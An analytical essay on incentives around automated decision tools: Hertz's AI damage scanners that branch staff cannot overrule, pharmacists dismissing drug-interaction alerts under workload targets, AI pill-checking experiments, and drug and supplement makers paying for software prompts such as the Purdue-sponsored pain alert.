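A dealership's service adviser can delete a finding before the customer sees it, but Hertz's branch staff apparently can't. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, describes a Reddit post by a customer who went back to the car after receiving a damage notice, saw nothing wrong and recorded a video. According to the post, the employees and managers at the branch all blamed the "AI scanner", told the customer to contact customer support and said they had no control over the claim. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but it fits Hertz's own account of the process, in which nobody at the branch has to approve a bill, and the Rogers case, where an employee's inspection made no difference.

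The app shows customers the scanner's images, and staff tell them about the scanner. Nobody hides its role, so this isn't error laundering. If the scanner is wrong, the charge stands because the employee who could walk over to the car has no authority to cancel it. Sales incentives aren't needed to explain this, since an employee on a flat salary couldn't cancel the charge either.

Telling customers that a machine had found the damage did help some of them, though not at the counter. Adam Foley, who advises companies on using AI, received a $350 bill for two small dents, including a $190 processing fee. ACS reports that he got 20 automated messages over seven weeks, threatening court fees. He complained on LinkedIn, the national press picked up the story, and Hertz waived the charges. "When we fall short, we work to make it right," the company told CBS News for *Behind the controversial AI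 tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*. Foley believes the charges would still stand without the publicity. He could write the post because he knew that a machine had found the dents, unlike the driver whose service adviser passed off a camera's reading as his own experience.

However, blaming the scanner can obscure Hertz's own part. UVeye told CBS News that it calibrates its scanners to detect different levels of damage for different clients. The size of dent that leads to a bill is therefore partly a business decision, and the fees are entirely one. When Hertz credits the system with "precision, objectivity, and transparency", it comes close to agency laundering, because customers may think the machine made those decisions. In the opinion piece *AI in Car Rental Should Be the Customer’s Advocate, Not Accuser*, industry consultant DiPrima (2025) calls the disputes "a company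 policy problem" rather than a technology problem.

Hertz has had a gentler policy in Europe. Its undated *Damage Policy* there counts minor scratches and small dents as fair wear and tear. Under the policy, counter staff evaluate the charge for simple damage when the customer isn't present.

### Questions from Congress

On August 20, 2025, Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on technology, wrote to Hertz's chief executive, Gil West. In the letter, published by the House Oversight Committee (2025), she described Hertz as "apparently the only" US rental company to send customers damage assessments without human review, and asked for a staff briefing within a week. She cited a New York Post article for the claim, but other companies' statements are consistent with it. Sixt says a person always reviews potential damage, Avis says its process "remains human-led", and Enterprise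 says it doesn't use AI to review damage.

Six days later a Democratic senator, Blumenthal (2025), sent Hertz ten questions. He asked how accurate the scanners and the employees were, what minimum accuracy Hertz had been willing to accept, and how many customers had settled within the discount period. He also asked how many claims involved damage that an employee's visual inspection had not found. That number would be especially useful because it would show how often employees might have stopped a bill if they had been allowed to, though not how often they would have been right.

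Hertz doesn't appear to have published a reply to either letter, though it may have briefed the subcommittee privately. In April 2026 Carscoops noted that there was still no breakdown of false positives and no data showing that Hertz systematically bills for damage people can't see. Hertz also hadn't told Carscoops whether it repairs the damage it charges for.

In its defense, Hertz says that it had scanned over 675,000 rentals by late August 2025 and that more than 97% showed no billable damage, so at most about 20,000 did. Sherwood News points out that 3% is well above the historical industry average of less than 1%. The increase could come from real dents that employees used to miss, as UVeye promises when it advertises "5X more damage than manual checks". It could also come from false alarms or billing for marks that companies once ignored.

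The 97% figure is consistent with each of these explanations. If Hertz had wrongly billed 0.5% of the rentals it scanned, that would be about 3,400 bills, or one in six of those it could have sent, and the 97% figure would still be correct.

Customers have continued to complain. Inside Edition's *Hertz Installs AI Scanners to Check Drivers’ Cars for Damage* (2025) featured two more of them in December, and *AI Rental Car Scans Produce Questionable Reports, Real Bills* (Stewart, 2026) described new anger at Hertz and Sixt in February. The Autopian reported that a law firm was looking for customers Hertz had charged, but no lawsuit over the scanners seems to have followed. In April 2026 Jack Schlossberg, then a congressional candidate in New York, called on the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. An FTC spokesman replied that the agency doesn't take demands from candidates or disclose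 whether investigations exist, according to Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK’s Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026). No regulator appears to have announced any action against Hertz over the scanners since.

### The rental industry's own advice

The trade press worried early on about the bad publicity. In Auto Rental News' *Finding A Middle Way On AI-Driven Rental Car Fees* (September 2025), operators at a Southern California rental company recommended that a person check every AI finding before the company tells the customer. They also advised against charging for scratches under an inch, or for anything beyond the repair. If charged only for the repair, Patrick would have owed $250 instead of $440, and Rogers $80 instead of $195.

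Auto Rental News' *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (2026) says the industry held its first open discussion of the issue at the International Car Rental Show in Texas in May 2026. The article mainly concludes that AI should not make the final decision to charge a renter. It treats the images as trustworthy, but compares the decision to speeding enforcement, where police could in principle ticket every driver going 66 in a 65-mph zone. Its advice to operators includes publishing which kinds of damage they will absorb and showing customers the images at the start of the rental. It also warns that operators who treat damage detection as a profit center could lose customers' trust.

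*Using AI to Create Clarity, Not Conflict, in Rental Car Damage* (Havel, 2026) also calls for human review before a company contacts the customer. Havel now sells inspection software, so he has an interest in making the technology acceptable, but he also knows the job because he used to manage Enterprise branches. He says staff, particularly at airport branches, have to work fast while balancing service and documentation.

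All of this is advice, and one of its stated purposes is to keep regulators from intervening. Auto Rental News favors letting each company set its own policy over adopting a common standard. It also says that companies must train employees to use common sense and forgive a charge when circumstances justify it. Training alone would not be enough at a branch whose managers say they have no control over the claim.

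Auto Rental News has suggested insurance against minor scratches, at perhaps $5 a day, which would also give staff something new to sell. An agent who earned commission on it would have a good reason to tell customers about the scanner and make it sound strict.

### What a human reviewer would add

Sixt says it already does what the industry recommends, but its customers still complain. Kelli Groh returned a Sixt car in Washington in June 2025, and an employee told her it didn't need inspecting because the process was "all AI". Two days later Sixt contacted her about four scratches and dents. According to The Washington Times, Sixt didn't send the photographs she repeatedly asked for, and it dropped the claim after she posted one-star reviews. Another customer received a bill for nearly $900 and waited four months for an invoice, while Sixt passed the debt to a collection agency. The scanner's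 photographs showed none of the damage on the invoice. Sixt dropped that claim too, after the customer complained to the Better Business Bureau and a Florida state agency.

These are a few complaints out of an unknown number of rentals, and the Better Business Bureau couldn't tell whether AI had increased disputes. But if Sixt's account is accurate, a person approved each of these claims. It is unclear how Sixt judges its reviewers' work.

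The way a company judges its reviewers could greatly affect how many wrong bills reach customers. Suppose a scanner flags 100 cars, 20 of them wrongly, and each bill is $195. A reviewer judged on accuracy drops 15 of the 20 wrong claims and, by mistake, 5 of the 80 right ones. The company sends out 80 bills worth $15,600. A reviewer judged on money recovered drops only 2 of the wrong claims and none of the right ones, so the company sends out 98 bills worth $19,110. The second reviewer catches 10% of the wrong claims, compared with 75% for the first, but appears to do over a fifth better when measured by the amount billed.

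The vendors encourage companies to focus on how much money the scanners bring in. UVeye advertises "6X higher total value of damage captured", and the head of Ravin AI, another scanning company, says that automated scans recover an average of 20% more for damage per rental. As the invented reviewers show, a gain of that size could come from charging more people for damage that isn't there.

A reviewer judged on money would still have a reason to drop claims against customers who complain publicly, because a public dispute can cost more than $195. Sixt's late reversals would fit that pattern, although they would also fit a reviewer who checked properly only the second time. If claims are dropped because customers complain, those who pay quietly will not benefit from the review.

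Requiring human review would therefore help most if the reviewer gained nothing from approving a claim and could examine more than the scanner's pictures. Groh suggested that companies point out scratches and dents when the customer returns the car, so that the two can discuss them in person. This would slow down the return lane, causing one of the delays the scanners are meant to eliminate. But an employee standing beside the Rogerses' minivan could have run a hand over the door to check whether the mark was a shadow.

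## Pharmacists and the safety warnings they dismiss

Unlike Hertz's branch staff, who can't overrule the scanner, pharmacists can dismiss their software's warnings with a few keystrokes, and they seem to dismiss most of the ones they see. They are often right to, because many of the warnings are about things that don't matter. But when a pharmacist dismisses one of the few that do matter, the patient still gets the drug and may never learn there was a warning.

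When a pharmacist dismisses a correct warning, the patient never hears it, which is almost the reverse of error laundering. Error laundering can also happen at a pharmacy, if the software misses a dangerous drug combination and the patient takes the pharmacist's silence as approval.

### From the prescription to the warning

When pharmacy staff enter a prescription, software compares the new drug with the others on the patient's record. It checks for interactions (drugs that do harm together), doses that are too high or too low, and drugs that duplicate each other. Insurers run similar checks while processing the claim. If a check produces a warning, the pharmacist can act on it, for example by calling the doctor, or override it and fill the prescription. According to CMS, the agency that oversees the public insurance program Medicaid, 209 of 215 Medicaid managed-care plans let pharmacists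 override these warnings in fiscal 2023. Virginia's Medicaid program refuses the claim if the pharmacist can't give a clinical reason for the override.

Most of these checks follow fixed rules. CMS's *FFY 2024 Medicaid Fee-for-Service (FFS) Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Annual Survey* asks states which "table driven" source their warnings come from and offers three commercial databases as answers: First Databank, Medi-Span and Micromedex. A warning appears if the table pairs the new drug with one the patient already takes, often regardless of whether the patient is at any real risk.

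Machine learning is starting to see limited use in warning systems. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes software that learns how individual prescribers respond to warnings and uses this to suppress some of them. Single hospitals have shown that this is feasible, but it carries the same risk as training a brake camera on sales. If a clinician dismisses a serious warning because she is in a hurry, the log records the warning as unwanted, and the software may stop showing it.

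### How many warnings they override

There is less evidence on community pharmacies than on hospitals. At nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 warnings in the last three months of 2024, or roughly 20 per pharmacist per working day. More than a third concerned duplicate drugs. The override rate can't be calculated from that count because it excludes the warnings pharmacists accepted. *Hospital Pharmacists’ Perceptions and Decision-Making Related to Drug-Drug Interactions* cites an override rate of up to 71.9% for pharmacists in daily practice.

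In a much smaller set of observations in community pharmacies, pharmacists overrode all 51 interaction warnings that came up. They did nothing further in 74% of cases, warned the patient in 19%, and consulted the physician in 7%. The physician changed the drug in fewer than half of those consultations. Pharmacists had to clear the message to continue with the prescription, so the 100% override rate includes cases where they acted on the warning.

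Most of the hospital figures are for the doctors who prescribe the drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90% for physicians. But in a Saudi sample of 46,212 medication warnings, analyzed in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians overrode only 22% in the emergency room and under 30% elsewhere.

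Here too, some overrides are not really dismissals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings in 2020. The two most common reasons, together 60% of the total, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". Those who did so followed the advice, though the system counted them as rejecting it. But a busy doctor may just pick the first plausible reason on the list.

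Studies vary widely in how many overrides they judge appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction warnings alone, the range was 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate. Differences this large probably reflect the warnings each hospital chose to display and the reviewers' standards as much as the care clinicians took.

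In one of the larger studies, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides advised a change in only 3.2% of them. Half of the warnings concerned a single combination of two blood thinners. The software seems to class far too many warnings as very severe, although a pharmacist's decision not to intervene doesn't prove that the override was safe.

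*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings. Reviewers looked at 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. If the 496 overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all the warnings they saw. That is likely an overestimate, since the sample came from the heaviest overriders. Still, clinicians at these practices made many inappropriate overrides, even though they overrode warnings far less often than those at the teaching hospital.

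### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for bad overrides is alert fatigue. Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings stop weighing each one and dismiss the relevant ones too. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* compares this to crying wolf. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms build over time. Unlike someone with algorithm aversion, a fatigued pharmacist might say the software is useful and still not read its warnings.

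Some evidence suggests that the number of warnings matters. The 2026 review of hospital software describes a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 warnings per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports. It was also cross-sectional, so wards with more warnings may have been busier in other ways.

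A high override rate alone doesn't show that pharmacists have alert fatigue. If 90% of warnings are irrelevant, an attentive pharmacist should dismiss 90% of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of alert fatigue in the literature, which makes it hard to say how much of the harm fatigue causes.

Showing fewer warnings is the obvious remedy, but the system may then miss real dangers. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* treats the choice as a signal detection problem, in which a system that catches more real dangers usually raises more false alarms too. Vendors presumably lean toward warning too much, because they are more easily blamed for a missing warning than for one that a pharmacist dismissed.

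### The Tribune's test of 255 pharmacies

In 2016 the Chicago Tribune tested what patients hear at the counter, which none of these rates shows. A physician wrote prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in and around Chicago, elsewhere in Illinois and in neighboring states, according to Columbia Journalism Review. One pair was clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Together they can break down muscle tissue and cause fatal kidney failure.

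*Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016) reported that pharmacies sold both drugs without a warning in 52% of the tests. A CVS in Evanston had the antibiotic and the cholesterol drug ready within minutes. CVS failed 63% of the time. Walgreens had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, which Pharmacy Daily noted was still almost one in three. Independent pharmacies had the highest, at 72%, according to *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers* (Becker's Hospital Review).

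The test has an advantage over the override studies because the reporters knew that every pair deserved a warning, so nobody had to judge afterward whether an override was appropriate. But the result doesn't show whether the pharmacists dismissed a warning or their software never displayed one. *Pharmacy chains update safety protocols for drug interactions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that CVS responded by upgrading its alert system. That would help most if the software had been at fault.

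These figures are now ten years old, and later inspections have measured other things. In 2020, Oklahoma's pharmacy board fined CVS over conditions at four pharmacies. At one of them, investigators found 66 errors in 305 prescriptions, or nearly 22%. That rate covers mistakes in filling prescriptions at a store already under investigation, so it can't update the Tribune's 63%.

### Prescription targets and timers

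The Oklahoma figure appears in a complaint that the Justice Department (2024) filed against CVS in December 2024. The government alleged that CVS pharmacists had filled opioid prescriptions despite clear signs that the prescriptions were illegitimate, and it blamed pressure from the company's staffing and pay. Much of the alleged pressure would have applied to every prescription, including those with an interaction warning.

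According to the complaint, CVS based bonuses and performance reviews partly on "script count to budget", the number of prescriptions a pharmacist filled compared with the number headquarters expected. Controlled drugs such as opioids nominally stopped counting toward this after 2012. The government argued that pharmacists still had an incentive to rush opioid prescriptions, because these took time away from prescriptions that did count. By the same reasoning, pharmacists have an incentive to ignore a safety warning even if no bonus rewards ignoring it, because reading it takes time they could spend filling prescriptions that count.

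The complaint also describes a screen that listed each store's pending tasks. A prescription that a customer wanted in 15 minutes turned yellow as the deadline approached and red once it had passed, and CVS allegedly judged staff partly on how well they avoided red ones. When a store filled fewer prescriptions than expected, headquarters cut its staff hours. Headquarters also allegedly set the time allowed for each task by timing pharmacists who already met its targets, without asking whether they were doing the checks properly. If some of them met the targets by skipping checks, the time allowed for everyone else would not have fully included those checks.

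One pharmacist told the company's ethics line that they often "blew through" computer warnings about dangerous drug combinations because they could barely keep up with their work. According to the government, a district leader admitted that pharmacists ticked a box to say they had called a prescriber when they hadn't. That casts doubt on rules like Virginia's, which rely on the pharmacist to justify each override, because the reason entered in the log may be false.

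In October 2026, CVS settled a Justice Department case over opioid prescriptions for $315 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under an agreement with the Drug Enforcement Administration, it must also monitor its pharmacies for potentially illegal dispensing and evaluate doctors it suspects of illegal prescribing (Claims Journal, *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million*, 2026). The company strongly disagreed with the allegations. It had earlier complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (Richer, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

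The government made similar allegations against Walgreens in January 2025, including that the company pressured its pharmacists to fill prescriptions without taking the time to confirm they were lawful. Walgreens settled a few months later for up to $350 million. Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens will pay up to $350M in settlement with DOJ* reports that the company agreed to pay $300 million plus interest over six years and said it wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. Both companies settled, so no court in these cases decided whether the targets caused the bad dispensing.

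Pharmacists' unions still complain that their members are rushed. Members of the Pharmacy Guild said CVS expects them to spend less than a minute reviewing each prescription, according to GoLocalProv's *CVS Pharmacists Demand “Safe Staffing Levels, Realistic Workloads”*. CVS disputed some of the union's claims.

### Do pharmacists dismiss warnings to make the sale?

Pharmacists have an incentive to dismiss safety warnings, because acting on one takes time and might lose the sale. But hospital doctors, who generally earn nothing from the drugs they prescribe, override 80% to 90% of interaction warnings, compared with the 71.9% cited for pharmacists. Profit on the drug therefore isn't necessary for a high override rate, and irrelevant warnings are enough to produce one.

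However, the comparison can't show that incentives are harmless. Suppose 1,000 warnings appear and 50 of them matter. An unhurried pharmacist acts on 45 of the 50, and on 55 of the others to be safe, so she overrides 900. A pharmacist working against a timer acts on only 10 of the 50 and on 50 of the others, so he overrides 940. He has dismissed 40 warnings that mattered, compared with her 5, but their override rates are 94% and 90%, a difference too small to notice given the variation among the studies above.

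Doctors and pharmacists also face different decisions when they see a warning. A doctor is reconsidering her own order and may be reluctant to change it. A pharmacist sees the prescription later and may assume that the doctor has already considered the danger. This deference to the doctor, rather than to the machine, would lead even a pharmacist on a flat salary to dismiss warnings. Doctors are short of time too, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of being rushed.

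The Tribune's results don't settle it either. CVS did much worse than Walgreens, yet the government later accused both of pressing pharmacists to work too fast. The independents, which have no corporate headquarters setting timers, did worst. That counts against the idea that chains' targets are the main cause, though independent pharmacists who own their stores have a sales incentive too, because they keep the profit on each sale.

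This evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of how much pay contributes to dismissed warnings, but rewards for speed seem a more plausible explanation than profit on particular drugs. The CVS complaint describes rewards for filling many prescriptions quickly, and a pharmacist under that system has a reason to dismiss a warning about a cheap generic as fast as one about an expensive drug. Profit is a more direct concern when a drug maker has paid for the prompts.

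Researchers may be able to test this at Walgreens, which RetailWire reported has stopped using task-based metrics to evaluate pharmacists. Such metrics typically include weekly targets for prescriptions and vaccinations. Researchers could compare how often Walgreens pharmacists acted on severe warnings before and after the change, and use a chain that kept its targets as the control group. They would need to check what the pharmacists dispensed, since the reasons in the log may not be true. A chain could run a cheaper test itself by comparing overrides when the screen was full of red prescriptions with overrides in a quiet hour.

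### Checking pills with an AI that is sometimes wrong

A newer kind of AI helps pharmacists with a later step, checking that the pills in the bottle match the label. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that error rates at this stage can exceed 1% and that recent image-recognition models are more than 98% accurate. Most of their alarms could still be false. If 100 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong pills, and the AI correctly classifies 98% of both the good and the bad bottles, it will flag 98 bad bottles and 198 good ones. Two out of three alarms would then waste the pharmacist's time and begin to cause alert fatigue.

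Experiments at the University of Michigan tested whether showing pharmacists an AI's level of certainty helps them. For *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, researchers recruited licensed pharmacists through professional networks in Minnesota and Michigan in 2023. Each did 100 mock checks with an AI's help and 100 without, in random order. Half got a "black-box" AI, which didn't indicate its certainty, and the other half got one that did.

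*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* tracked pharmacists' eye movements during the same kind of task. The pharmacists saw a reference photograph next to one of the filled pills. The black-box AI marked whether the imprint, color, shape and score (the groove for splitting a pill) matched. The other version added a chart of the model's probabilities, so pharmacists could tell a confident match from a doubtful one.

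The two kinds of AI error may also affect trust differently. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* hypothesized that pharmacists would lose more trust when the AI missed a wrong pill than when it raised a false alarm. That would be reasonable, since a miss can poison someone and a false alarm only requires a second look. But at a busy counter, pharmacists would notice false alarms rather than misses, because a miss looks like a correct match until a patient complains.

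These experiments varied what the AI showed but not how the pharmacists were paid. A further trial could use the same photographs and pay some pharmacists by the number of bottles they cleared and others for the errors they caught. If the first group ignored the probability chart, a better display would do little to help pharmacists who work against a timer.

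## Prompts that a drug or supplement maker paid for

In July 2016 an alert about pain began appearing in medical-records software used by tens of thousands of American doctors and other clinicians. A maker of opioids had paid for the alert and helped design it. Five years earlier, Australia's pharmacy owners had planned prompts for pharmacists to suggest one company's supplements with certain prescriptions. Both systems were meant to sell products, unlike ordinary safety alerts, which may be irrelevant but have no sales purpose. Both followed fixed rules, such as showing a prompt when a patient had twice reported pain, and neither used machine learning. They still matter for AI because the worker and the patient would see only a neutral-looking prompt, and a machine-learning model could produce one that looks the same.

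### How an opioid maker helped write a pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its software free and earned money partly by building alerts for drug companies. When prosecutors charged it in January 2020, it admitted that the account in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) was true. That document calls the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, an analysis of the settlement, identifies the company as Purdue Pharma.

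Purdue and Practice Fusion had first discussed software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but dropped the idea. By 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered an alert that could "influence provider behavior". Its account director calculated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue, about six to eight times what it spent. He told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." They would explain it to Purdue in person.

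Purdue agreed in March 2016 to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of existing records. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products in particular.

Marketing staff had already begun editing the alert. In January, Purdue's director of online marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. These drugs act over many hours and carry a higher risk of fatal overdose. The label on Purdue's leading one reserved it for severe, constant pain that other treatments couldn't control. Five days later, Practice Fusion's account director sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Neither man was a doctor. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.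 The account director was the only Practice Fusion employee to earn a commission on the deal, so the person with the sales incentive worked at the software company rather than in the doctor's office.

In April, Purdue asked Practice Fusion to take the other treatments on the list from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article and add opioids. The article was about preventing opioid abuse and warned that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had just advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, to start with short-acting ones. People working on the alert at both companies read this guidance and left it out. The US Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the charges, quotes from a list of concerns that a Purdue doctor had written about the project,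 including that it "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

The final version had three alerts. One encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale of zero to ten. Another suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The last called for a treatment plan and offered an alphabetical drop-down menu that included biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, surgery and opioids, "long-acting/extended release" among them. Opioids weren't at the top, and the menu didn't name any Purdue product. But it was the same whether the pain was moderate or severe, and whether or not the patient had ever taken an opioid.

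### Did doctors prescribe more opioids?

The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019. The company admitted that clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. In the charges, the US Department of Justice also attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts, but the company did not admit to that estimate.

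The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because doctors who treat more people in pain would probably see more of the alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. An internal Purdue document mentions a control group, but the settlement papers don't explain how it was chosen.

A poster that Practice Fusion and Purdue presented at a symposium seems to contradict this. It showed that the share of treatment plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. Prosecutors objected that the poster counted what doctors wrote in plans, not what they prescribed. The number of plans had also grown, since doctors who saw the alerts recorded at least 4,800 more plans a month than those who didn't. If the total rose by more than about 64%, more plans included opioids than before, despite the lower share.

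In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue data in which only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterward, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. The companies still didn't change the menu. The result doesn't prove that the drugs worked badly, because patients on them may have been the hardest to treat.

Even if the prosecutors' estimate is right, the alerts rarely led to an extra prescription. "Tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions means fewer than 100,000, or less than one for every 2,300 alerts. Many of the alerts only asked for information about the patient's pain, so this isn't the rate at which clinicians overrode them. But it shows how a prompt that clinicians nearly always ignore can still put many people on a dangerous drug.

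### The penalties

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the money from Purdue, and $118.6 million in civil settlements. Besides the opioid alert, the civil settlements covered allegations about thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored and about false statements Practice Fusion had made to get its software certified. No court ruled on those allegations.

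Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case if Practice Fusion published documents about the scheme and had an outside organization approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The agreement therefore still allowed sponsored alerts. Practice Fusion's parent company, Veradigm (2020), told investors that the oversight would last three years. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had violated the agreement, and the two sides settled that dispute (*The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*).

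*Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* found six settlements with makers of medical-records software after 2009. Only the one with Practice Fusion involved influencing clinicians to prescribe opioids. This could mean the practice is rare or hard to detect. According to the deferred prosecution agreement, the US Department of Justice gave Practice Fusion no credit for coming forward, because the company had not disclosed the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue.

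### From the doctor's screen to the pharmacy

The intermediaries in this case were doctors. Purdue could influence them by paying the company that wrote their prompts, without paying the doctors themselves. The same could happen to pharmacists, who also rely on software without knowing who funded each message.

A paid prompt in a doctor's office can also affect the pharmacy. A prescription that began with Purdue's menu looked like any other at the pharmacy counter, so a pharmacist who might have questioned a drug company's suggestion would see only a doctor's decision. Two professionals would then seem to the patient to agree, though neither knew about the payment.

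A prompt to sell a supplement is riskier in one respect, because the pharmacist can recommend the product and sell it on the spot without a prescription, and the pharmacy keeps the profit.

### Supplements to go with the prescription

In September 2011 the supplement maker Blackmores and the Pharmacy Guild of Australia, which represents pharmacy owners, announced a plan for software that would prompt pharmacists to suggest products from Blackmores' "Companions" range. The prompt would appear when a pharmacist entered a prescription for one of four common types of drug. *Pharmacy faux pas* (McCredie, 2011) lists the pairings as a probiotic with antibiotics, zinc with blood pressure drugs, magnesium with drugs for stomach acid, and a combination of coenzyme Q10 and vitamin D3 with statins, which lower cholesterol. The Guild's president, Kos Sclavos, said the products could accompany more than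 58 million prescriptions a year. If 1% of those had led to a sale, Blackmores would have sold more than 580,000 packs a year.

Blackmores was to pay for the prompts, but the amount was never made public. The public health academic Ken Harvey pointed out in *A call for independent information about complementary products* that the software would recommend only one brand and that pharmacists would profit from following its recommendations. Blackmores' chief executive, Christine Holgate, told the trade press that her company could supply the "Coke and fries" to go with prescription drugs, and described the products as "a new and important revenue stream" for pharmacies, as Australian Food News reported in *Australian pharmacies under fire over Dietary Supplement deal* (2011).

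The main objection was that most customers wouldn't need the supplements. The National Prescribing Service, an independent source of advice on medicines, reviewed the evidence and found nothing to support taking them routinely. Smith and Newby (2011), in *A most trusted profession ...?*, explain that the idea could still sound scientific because, for instance, some blood pressure drugs are associated with lower levels of zinc in the blood, and statins with lower levels of coenzyme Q10. But that doesn't mean everyone who takes these drugs would benefit from a supplement. Paul Glasziou, a professor of evidence-based practice, argued that if the evidence did support routine use, clinical guidelines should recommend it.

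Critics also worried about the cost and interactions with patients' other medicines. A spokesman for pharmacy students objected to a program that would name a brand without considering the patient's history. Australia's medicines regulator wrote to the Guild on September 29 to ask about the arrangement, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2011). Scoop's *GPs and pharmacists united on evidence-based medicines* reported that organizations of doctors and pharmacists in New Zealand, including its Pharmacy Guild, agreed that such selling would not be appropriate there.

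Blackmores' chairman, Marcus Blackmore, replied that strong scientific evidence supported the range and that "a pharmacist would only recommend a product to a customer if it were appropriate", according to Pharmacy Daily's *A complementary debate* (2011). When the Guild withdrew from the deal on October 5, it said that the prompt was optional and that pharmacists had no "direct incentive" to sell the products, according to its statement in Croakey's *Pharmacy Guild deal with Blackmores ends in tears* (2011). It added that the software would have covered only one of the four products at first, in a pilot starting in November at the earliest. The Guild may have been right that nobody would pay pharmacists for each sale, but those who owned their pharmacies would still have earned the profit.

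The Guild blamed the withdrawal on public concern and "ill-informed and inflammatory" reporting. Harvey replied that "it was the deal that was ill-informed" (McNamara, 2011, *Improve regulation in wake of 'Coke and fries' deal*). The prompts never went live, so nobody can know how many pharmacists would have followed them.

A second deal soon drew similar criticism. Pfizer was paying pharmacies $7 for each patient they enrolled in one of its "support" programs, which sent advice to people taking nine of its drugs. The Conversation's *One wrong foot after another* says that Pfizer also paid a Guild subsidiary for software prompts, and that pharmacists apparently didn't tell patients about the fee. International Business Times' *Pharmacy Guild in Hot Water Again Over Alleged Pfizer Kickbacks to Chemists* reported that Pfizer's Australian head, John Latham, told ABC radio the deal was "totally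 different" because pharmacists would discuss only the drug that the doctor had already prescribed. The deal did differ in that nobody would leave with an extra product. But the cholesterol drug Lipitor was about to lose its patent, and a patient who received Pfizer's weekly emails might be less willing to switch to a cheaper generic.

After an earlier outcry, Australia's drug industry had already adopted a rule against advertising prescription products in prescribing software. As worded, the rule did not cover supplements or pharmacists' dispensing software.

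### Why a careful worker might not notice

Marcus Blackmore's defense relies on the pharmacist to reject a bad suggestion. An honest pharmacist with plenty of time might still accept it, because the prompt would be working as intended. When a brake camera mistakes a shadow for wear, an adviser can see the error by looking at the pads. But a pharmacist who checked the claim about zinc would have found research that seemed to support it. To see the problem, she would have needed to know that nobody had shown a benefit from routine use, which the National Prescribing Service had to review the evidence to establish.

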